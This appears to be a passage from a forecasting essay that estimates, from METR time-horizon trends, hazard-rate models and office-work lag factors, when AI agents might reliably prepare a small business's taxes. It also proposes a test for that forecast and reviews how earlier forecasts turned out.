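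S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon h works like a half-life. An agent with a 27-hour horizon completes half of 27-hour tasks, 36% of 40-hour tasks and a quarter of 54-hour tasks. The calculation is the same as multiplying success rates over many steps, except that each step is a minute of human work.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon an agent needs for a given success rate s, which is h = t / log₂(1/s). To complete 80% of 40-hour tasks, the agent needs a horizon of about 124 hours, which is 2.2 doublings above 27 hours. To complete 95%, it needs about 540 hours, or 4.3 doublings. Counting from the November report gives these dates for software tasks:

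| Doubling time | 50% success on 40-hour tasks | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | January 2027 | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2027 | March 2028 | May 2029 |

The doubling time hardly affects the first date but moves the last one by more than a year, so whether the recent pace continues matters much more to someone who wants a dependable agent.

### How far behind is office work?

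If an agent's horizon for office work is k times shorter than for software and grows at the same rate, office work reaches any given horizon later by

delay = doubling time × log₂(k)

For k = 10, the delay is 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the recent pace and 23 months at the older one. The hard part is estimating k.

In its 2025 comparison of existing tests in several fields, METR estimated that models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer visually, on OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap equals a delay of 19 to 24 months, close to METR's own estimate of about two years.

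METR called its OSWorld estimate highly uncertain. It had only overall scores, so it had to assume that β was 0.6, as on its software tasks. It also noted that OSWorld's designers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. The best models now rarely misclick, so part of the gap METR measured has probably closed.

*OSWorld 2.0* provides a more recent estimate, using a cruder version of the same method. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks in September 2026, and the median task takes a person 1.6 hours. If every task had the median length and β were again 0.6, the model's horizon would be about 1.1 hours, which is 25 times shorter than the 27-hour figure. That figure is two months newer, and allowing for two months of growth reduces k to about 17. The delay is then 15 to 17 months.

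These two estimates of k aren't strictly comparable. The short tasks in the original OSWorld mainly tested whether an agent could operate the screen, while those in *OSWorld 2.0* also test whether it can keep its work consistent over a long task. The annotators in *OSWorld 2.0* may also have taken longer than professionals would, which would make the agents' horizons look too long.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a third comparison, between the length of task that models complete in real work at OpenAI and Google and the horizons expected from METR's trend. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calculated the expected horizons from the models' scores on a general index of capability, so they are not METR measurements. The work was research rather than bookkeeping, but the ratios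 suggest that models fall far short of the trend even on work close to software when it comes from real projects.

A value of about 20 is a reasonable central guess, and 10 and 40 are plausible alternatives. The table adds the resulting delays to the dates for software.

| k | Doubling time | 50% success on 40-hour tasks | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 months | January 2028 | July 2028 | March 2029 |
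| 20 | 3.6 months | May 2028 | November 2028 | June 2029 |
| 40 | 3.6 months | August 2028 | February 2029 | October 2029 |
| 10 | 7 months | February 2029 | February 2030 | May 2031 |
| 20 | 7 months | September 2029 | September 2030 | December 2031 |
| 40 | 7 months | April 2030 | April 2031 | July 2032 |

Patel's date of 2028 fits the faster rows of the table if he would accept an agent that succeeds about half the time. The date depends more on the pace of progress than on k, because an error of a factor of two in k moves it by only one doubling time.

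### Does office work improve at the same speed?

The delay formula requires the horizons for software and computer use to grow equally fast. METR's 2025 comparison found similar growth for computer use, and later results allow a rough check. If the computer-use horizon in March 2025 was 40 to 100 times shorter than about 100 minutes, it was between 1 and 2.5 minutes. The estimate for September 2026 is about 65 minutes, which means five or six doublings in 18 months. One doubling every three to four months is close to the pace on software.

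This is encouraging, but the two results being compared come from different tests. The estimate also depends on which result is used. When *OSWorld 2.0* launched in June, the best model completed 20.6% of the tasks. Applying the same method to that result gives a horizon of only about 20 minutes and a doubling time of 3.5 to 5 months.

There are good reasons to expect slower growth in office work. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but it warns that other work may not have sped up similarly. The seven-month doubling time, which dates largely from before this speed-up, may therefore be a better guide for tasks that are hard to score. Naam finds that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. If that continues, k will rise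 and the delay will keep growing.

METR's tasks are also less messy than most office work. METR rates each one on sixteen kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. The tasks have a clear scope, need little outside information and come with automatic scoring, none of which is true of an owner's inbox. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In Hong's November test of Epoch AI's own work, no model met the standard for an employee, which fits this pattern.

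Progress can be much slower in some fields. METR's comparison included Tesla's self-driving software, which improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year. At that pace, the office horizon would take almost nine years, until 2035, to make the roughly 5.2 doublings from 1.1 hours to 40. Driving is a poor model for bookkeeping because an error can kill someone and every improvement needs road testing. But to expect a long wait, a forecaster has to believe that agents' progress on office work will be several times slower than it has been on software, not just that agents are far behind today. Even k = 100 delays them by only two years at the recent pace.

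The pace could also increase. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to speed up AI research, which would shorten the doubling time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the date for 95% success with k at 20 would move from June 2029 to September 2028. The dates for 50% success would move less because they involve fewer doublings.

### Equal multiples of task time are not equally hard

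A doubling time is most useful if each doubling represents a similar improvement. METR assumes this in fitting its curve, by treating a task's difficulty as a straight-line function of the logarithm of its length. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption by re-analysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models while allowing the line to bend.

They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent progress in the years after GPT-4 came from crossing this flat stretch. Outside it, the line relating difficulty to task length is close to straight, and for the strongest models the old and new methods give almost the same horizons. They accept that horizons have grown exponentially, which follows from the release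 dates and doesn't depend on their curve.

Their finding casts more doubt on a forecast than on the existing measurements. The tasks they analysed took people at most about 30 hours, and they see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same line. METR's newer tasks extend the range, but an agent needs a horizon of hundreds of hours to do week-long tasks reliably. If difficulty rises steeply between 40 and 400 hours, the 80% and 95% dates in the tables are too early, and if it flattens again, the dates are too late. The office horizon may have its own flat and steep stretches, which nobody has measured.

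METR's figures for how long tasks take people are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertain times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. If METR's times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace. The check did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

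### Failures that repeat

Ord's formula gives the average chance of success over many tasks, which can differ from the chance on a particular task. Real agents tend to succeed or fail at the same tasks repeatedly. An agent with a 50% average would therefore tend to succeed at least once in three attempts on fewer than 87.5% of tasks, the share expected if every attempt had an independent 50% chance.

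If attempts were independent and only task length affected the chance of success, about 60% of METR's sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. METR gives an example from GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each mixed task, three attempts would produce at least one success on only about 62% of all the tasks. Agents in office software also repeat mistakes, such as misreading the same figure every time, which similarly limits how much extra attempts help.

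An 80% success rate on week-long tasks could therefore mean that agents almost always complete four jobs out of five and almost never complete the fifth. In that case, we couldn't tell from the date they reach 80% whether they can prepare a tax return. But if an agent prepared last year's return correctly, its user would have more reason to trust it with this year's than the average success rate alone would suggest.

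Ord has since given up the constant hazard. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits a more flexible formula, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^c). A value of c = 1 gives the constant hazard, but the models clustered around 0.6, which means that failures become less frequent as a task goes on. Agents then do better than expected on tasks longer than their horizon and worse on shorter ones. They need a longer horizon before they can complete a 40-hour task reliably:

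| Curve | Horizon for 80% | Date | Horizon for 95% | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 124 hours | July 2027 | 540 hours | March 2028 |
| METR's curve, β = 0.6 | 198 hours | about October 2027 | 1,200 hours | July 2028 |
| Declining hazard, c = 0.6 | 265 hours | November 2027 | 3,070 hours | December 2028 |

These dates are for software tasks at the recent pace, and the delay for office work has to be added to them. The choice of curve moves the date for 80% success by four months and the date for 95% success by nine. METR's curve fits slightly better than the declining-hazard formula, but Ord doesn't think the data can show which is right at high success rates.

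A declining failure rate doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this decline even if the risk within each task stays constant or rises. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing per hour on half of its tasks and a constant 10% chance on the other half. The average risk starts at 5.5% an hour. After 20 hours, most of the attempts at hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining attempts is about 2.2% an hour.

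Ruiqi Zhao also tested whether the same steps become harder inside a longer task. Two small open models worked through a chain of steps, looking up a list entry at each one. When Zhao doubled the number of steps, both models made more mistakes on the steps that the short and long versions shared. For one model, the share of attempts with the first 48 steps correct fell by about 31 percentage points. The longer lists in the prompt explained much of the drop. The task was artificial and far from office work, but the result agrees with Chua's finding that agents do worse on a subtask inside a project than on the same subtask alone.

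### A newcomer's week, and a week in pieces

METR measures a task by how long it takes a newcomer, while Patel's week is how long the work takes a manager who knows the business. If a newcomer needed three times as long, the tax return would count as a 120-hour task. That adds 1.6 doublings, which makes every date later by about six months at the recent pace and eleven months at the older one. The owner can shorten the delay by giving the agent last year's return and a list of suppliers, because those records contain much of what the manager knows.

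Much of the tax job is also small, separate tasks, such as recording 300 receipts. If only 10 of the 40 hours have to be done as one connected task, the agent needs a horizon only a quarter as long for that part, and would reach it two doublings, or about seven months, sooner.

Dividing work into small tasks doesn't by itself make it more reliable, though, because every small task still has to come out right. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 27-hour horizon completes a 40-hour task 36% of the time. If someone divides the work into 40 one-hour parts, the agent gets each part right 97.5% of the time, but it still gets all 40 right only 36% of the time.

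Dividing the work into parts helps when something checks each part before the next one begins. If a perfect check caught every failure and the agent could retry each failed part once, with an independent chance of success, it would complete all 40 parts about 97% of the time. If half of the failures were certain to recur on the retry, that figure would fall to about 59%. Both figures are too high for office work, because they assume a horizon of 27 hours and the horizon for office work is much shorter.

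Zhao's experiment supports checking work along the way. When one of the models was given the correct value from the middle of a long chain and did the second half as a separate task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. Zhao points out that this requires a verified value to restart from. An agent doing taxes can check its list of receipts against the bank statement, so that part of the job can become a series of short tasks. But it has no such record to check against when it decides which purchases were for the business, and a wrong rule adopted on Monday could affect every decision for the rest of the week.

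## How to judge a forecast for a given year

Two forecasters who accept the same trends could still give opposite answers for 2028. The claim "an agent can do a small business's taxes" doesn't specify how many businesses, how often, or with how much help from the owner, so they would first have to agree on a test.

### A test that could settle the tax forecast

Patel came close to naming a success rate when he interviewed Douglas and Bricken, two Anthropic researchers. Douglas asked him what percentage of returns he would get wrong if he did everyone's taxes in America. Patel answered that he would succeed "at the median", and that he was asking the same of an AI. Bricken admitted that he had overpaid his own taxes as a graduate student because he missed a detail about Social Security. A fair test therefore has to compare the agent with people, since most people don't manage a perfect return.

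Paid tax preparers often make mistakes too. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sent undercover staff to 19 preparers, and 17 of them made errors, though GAO warns in *Paid Tax Return Preparers* against generalising from these visits. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *GAO Paid Tax Preparers More Likely to Err Than You* (2014), tax data from 2006 to 2009 showed errors in 60% of returns by paid preparers and 50% of returns by people who did their own. This doesn't prove that preparers are worse, because people with complicated taxes may be more likely to hire one.

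Business income seems to be especially difficult. In a more recent check, testers posing as low-income customers visited uncredentialed preparers in six states. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the most problematic area was Schedule C, the form for a sole owner's business income. Preparers left out cash income, estimated or invented deductions, and routinely failed to ask relevant questions. Most paid preparers face no testing or education requirements, according to GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), so the average preparer is a low standard. Patel's competent manager is a higher standard, and a credentialed accountant is a reasonable stand-in for that manager.

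The following rules would make the forecast testable. The numbers are open to argument, but forecasters should fix them before they see any results.

1. Businesses: 40 of them, in at least eight trades, each with a tax job that takes a competent manager 30 to 50 hours.
2. Records: the owner's real accounts or exact copies, with the duplicates, gaps and misfiled receipts left in. Some invoices exist only at the supplier.
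3. Questions: at most 20 per business, taking no more than an hour of the owner's time, and only about facts or decisions that are the owner's.
4. Attempts: one per business, with no engineer standing by.
5. Success: the tax owed is within 2% of the correct figure, no invoice above $100 is missing, and every deduction has support.
6. Comparison: credentialed accountants prepare the same 40 returns under the same rules. Reviewers grade both sets without knowing who prepared which.
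7. Cost: no more than $2,000 per correct return, including failed attempts. That is 40 hours at $50 an hour.
8. Availability: any small business can buy the agent by the closing date.

Human reviewers are worth the expense. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports that about 15% of the failure verdicts it audited were wrong, and tax returns leave more room for dispute than most test tasks. The organisers should also state publicly whether the developer trained the agent specifically on taxes, which Douglas's forecast assumed.

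### One success, half, or nearly all

Forty businesses are enough to tell a good agent from a very good one. An agent that gets 80% of returns right has less than a 1% chance of getting at least 38 of the 40 right. One that gets 95% right has about a two-thirds chance, so even a very good agent could narrowly fail.

A single success requires much less reliability. An agent with an independent 5% chance of completing each business's return will complete at least one of the 40 returns 87% of the time. The table applies the constant-hazard formula to all three standards, assuming that time horizons for office work are 20 times shorter than for software.

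| Standard | Correct returns out of 40 | Date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Date if every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 1 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| 50% | 20 | May 2028 | September 2029 |
| 95% | 38 | June 2029 | December 2031 |

At the faster pace, by the end of 2028 an agent would have succeeded at least once and reached a 50% success rate, but not a 95% one. The date of the first success is the least certain. On METR's own curve, which falls more gently for long tasks, an agent would already have had a 5% chance of success in late 2026.

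Software tasks show the same difference between succeeding once and succeeding reliably. METR's old task set had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

The cost rule also excludes lucky successes. Simular's agent Sai cost $15.70 per *OSWorld 2.0* task, so a job 25 times as long might cost about $390 per attempt. Each correct return would then cost about $785 at a 50% success rate but about $7,850 at 5%, and the owner would still have to work out which return is correct.

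How much weight to put on the 95% standard should depend on the accountants' results. If they get only 34 of the 40 returns right, an agent that gets 35 right is good enough to hire.

### How the Anthropic researchers' forecasts turned out

Douglas and Bricken's forecasts were for May and the end of 2026, so most of them can now be checked. Early in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, they also agreed that within about a year software agents would do close to a junior engineer's day of work.

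| Task | Forecast date | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer's day of software work | About May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February | Right |
| Three effects in Photoshop | May 2026 | The best screen-only agent completed 80% of short desktop tasks in April | Probably right |
| Booking a flight | May 2026 | The best agent scored 55% on the live websites of *EverydayBench* | Doubtful on difficult sites |
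| Clicking through TurboTax | May 2026 | The best agents rarely misclick in ordinary software | Probably right |
| Reliable expense reports | End of 2026 | Agents submitted flawed claims in June, and the best completed 42% of *OSWorld 2.0* tasks in September | Probably too early |
| Telling the user what it is unsure about | End of 2026 | GPT-6 Astra asks about missing facts, but agents seldom report their own errors | Half right |
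| The whole tax job | End of 2026, if a lab cared | No agent finished any of the 32 projects in the test by Chua | No public evidence of success |

The two researchers forecast progress on software and short tasks well but were too optimistic about connected office work. Users' impressions fit this pattern. Furze judged computer use mostly solved after trying Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on a few simple jobs, most of which came up while he was writing the article.

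The verdict on the expense-report forecast could still be unfair, because the forecast didn't define "reliably" with a number and no one has published results for the newest models on that task. Douglas had also warned, correctly, that getting models to recognise their own unreliability would be "somewhat tricky".

### Cotra's two forecasts

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest software horizon that anyone would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a few more in case the recent speed-up was real.

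Seven weeks later, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra now called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December. One of her reasons was that longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can share a month-long project but not an hour of debugging. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, they might organise much larger ones among themselves, though she thought this probably wouldn't fully work.

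In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, very close to the January median and about a quarter of the March guess. That guess was too high by 1.9 doublings, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace.

The comparison isn't quite a fair test of the March forecast, because METR had since added much longer tasks and, as Newsroom America reports, more open-ended ones. Cotra was guessing about tasks like the old ones. Those could no longer measure such long horizons, so nobody knows what the best models would have scored on them. A new model could also still have raised the figure in the last three weeks of December.

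Still, the March revision relied heavily on one measurement with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend, with a modest allowance for acceleration, came closer to the reported result. This is a reason not to move a forecast for the tax job by years because of a single impressive model.

The January forecasts also included two jobs closer to office work. Cotra was about 80% confident that by the end of 2026 AI could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, from the invitations to the food order, and about equally confident that it couldn't organise a typical wedding for 100. If these were hard to test, she planned to rely on the judgment of friends who know the models well. Forecasts about useful work often depend on this kind of judgment, which is one reason so few of them can be scored clearly.

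### Did forecasters err in one direction?

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 responded. Epoch AI compared their answers with the results. The best OSWorld score was 24.5% when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, and the actual score was 72.6%.

Forecasters on Metaculus came much closer. In June 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 72.3%, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 62.9% to 82.3%. Metaculus later showed an estimate of 71.9%. But only 11 or 12 people contributed, and by June they had seen several months of progress that the survey's respondents hadn't. Some of the accuracy was also luck, because the OSWorld team changed most of the tasks in July.

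On the other technical tests, respondents erred in both directions. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and the result was 80.9%. On Cybench, a set of security problems, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, where they expected 40% and the result was 40.7%.

The survey's respondents did worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that growth of 4.8 times in a year would have surprised most respondents anyway. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The result fell within 86% of the ranges for OSWorld, but only 58% of those for revenue.

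Forecasters underestimated how much people would pay for AI, while Douglas and Bricken overestimated how soon they could hand an expense report to an agent. Both were forecasting usefulness, but they erred in opposite directions, probably because customers will pay for help with parts of a job. An owner may buy an agent that sorts receipts even if it can't produce the finished tax return. Revenue is therefore poor evidence that agents will soon be able to do the whole tax job.

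Patel has argued that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but useful only as fast as pessimists predict. The survey offers some support for the first claim but, because of the revenue figures, little for the second.

Predicting next year's scores well also doesn't show who is right about the longer term. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413. Erdil could agree with him about every test score and still expect the tax return years later than he does, because they disagree about how much the scores mean for real work.

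### From three questions to a probability

A forecast for a given year can be broken into three questions:

1. Does the software trend continue at its recent pace?
2. Given that pace, is office work close enough behind for agents to reach an average 50% success rate on 40-hour tasks by the date?
3. Given both answers, can an agent on sale complete this particular job often enough to pass the test?

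For each possible trend, multiply the three probabilities, then add the results:

P(pass) = Σ P(trend) × P(lag short enough | trend) × P(reliable enough | trend, lag)

The numbers below are illustrative. They are based on two trends, a fast one in which the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and a slow one in which it doubles every 7 months, and on a requirement of 20 correct returns out of 40. As before, k is how many times shorter the horizon is for office work than for software. The second column gives the largest k at which agents would still reach a 40-hour office horizon in time. The third column assumes that k is probably between 10 and 40.

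| Date and trend | Largest k that works | Chance that k is small enough | Chance of enough reliability, if so | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027, fast | 9 | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| End of 2027, slow | 2.5 | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| End of 2028, fast | 89 | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| End of 2028, slow | 8 | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| End of 2030, fast | 9,000 | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| End of 2030, slow | 90 | 95% | 65% | 62% |

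Suppose the fast trend has a 60% chance and the slow one 40%. The probability for the end of 2028 is then 0.6 × 66.5% + 0.4 × 4%, or about 42%. The same calculation gives 5% for the end of 2027 and 81% for the end of 2030.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 5% | 42% | 81% |
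| Fast trend has a 30% chance | 2% | 23% | 71% |
| Fast trend has a 90% chance | 7% | 60% | 91% |
| k is probably between 20 and 80 | 1% | 37% | 79% |
| The agent must get 38 of 40 returns right | under 1% | 9% | 54% |

(The last row lowers the chance of enough reliability to 15% for 2028 and 85% for 2030 on the fast trend, and to almost nothing and 10% on the slow one.)

The 2028 figure depends mostly on the trend and the required success rate. Doubling k lowers it by only five percentage points. With the other starting numbers unchanged, Patel's even odds on 2028 imply a 74% chance of the fast trend.

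This also helps show where forecasters disagree. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. No weighting of the two trends in the table gives a probability close to that range. Anyone who agrees with them has to expect either a much smaller k or a faster trend than any so far. If k is 20, the horizon would have to double about every 2.7 months to reach 40 hours of office work by the end of 2027.

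Treating the three questions as independent can make the estimate too low. For 2028, the chance that k is small enough is 61% averaged over both trends. Multiplying a 60% chance of the fast trend by 61% and then by 70% reliability gives 26%. This counts the slow trend against the forecast twice, because the 61% already allows for it. The correct figure to use with the 60% is 95%, the chance that k is small enough on the fast trend. Treating the fast trend as a requirement also makes the estimate too low. For 2030, leaving out the slow trend would lower it from 81% to 56%, though agents could well pass by then without any more fast progress.

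Measurement errors can be connected too, so a longer software horizon doesn't necessarily mean an earlier date for office work. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise METR's software horizons by 28–47%. If the software horizon is really 37 hours instead of 27 and the office estimate stays the same, k rises from 20 to about 27 and the date doesn't change.

### Results that should change the estimate

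Some future results would be much more informative than others:

- Full completion of the longest *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, on which every model in the June comparison failed, should raise the estimate. A higher partial score on those tasks would mean less.
- Finished projects in Chua's test should raise it too, because they would show an agent keeping decisions and figures consistent across many applications. One wouldn't be enough. An agent with a 5% chance on each of the 32 projects would finish at least one 81% of the time. Half a dozen would be strong evidence.
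- More honest reports of unfinished work should raise it considerably. Suppose an agent gets 80% of returns right and warns the owner about three-quarters of its failures, with no false alarms. About 94% of the returns without a warning are then correct, and the owner knows which of the others to check.
- A falling cost per completed task should raise it, because the agent could then afford to check its work or try again. A lower price per attempt doesn't count if the agent also fails more often.
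- A model that meets Epoch AI's employee standard should raise it, because the people grading the work are the ones who would have to use it.
- Slower growth on software should lower it, especially for 2028. From 27 hours in November 2026, the fast trend leads to about 270 hours a year later and the slow one to about 90, so METR's results in late 2027 should show which one is right.
- Continued growth on software without any on long office tasks should also lower it, because k would be rising.

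Higher scores on short desktop tasks should hardly change the estimate any more. A video of an agent filing one tax return shouldn't change it much either, unless the developer also says how many attempts failed.

### Ability and adoption

An agent could pass the test and still have few customers. Bricken told Patel that it is easier to "bite the bullet" on a yearly chore than to set up a system for it, and that some people may want to keep a human involved. The owner also has to give the agent access to the email, bank and supplier accounts, which some banks and suppliers may not allow.

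Adoption could also come first, because people already delegate their taxes to preparers who make mistakes. More than half of individual US taxpayers used a paid preparer in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO, though preparers' errors can cost them tax benefits or lead to penalties. An owner might reasonably accept an agent that does the work no worse than a person for less money, provided someone pays for its mistakes.

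At least one company already sells something similar. Gaetano (2026), in *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee*, reports that the tax technology company Magnetic has released an agent said to handle nearly all the preparation of Form 1040, including parts that depend on context. The guarantee covers all returns, but it doesn't show how often the agent is wrong, since a company can build the cost of errors into its price. Preparing the form is also only part of Patel's job, so even widespread sales wouldn't settle his forecast.
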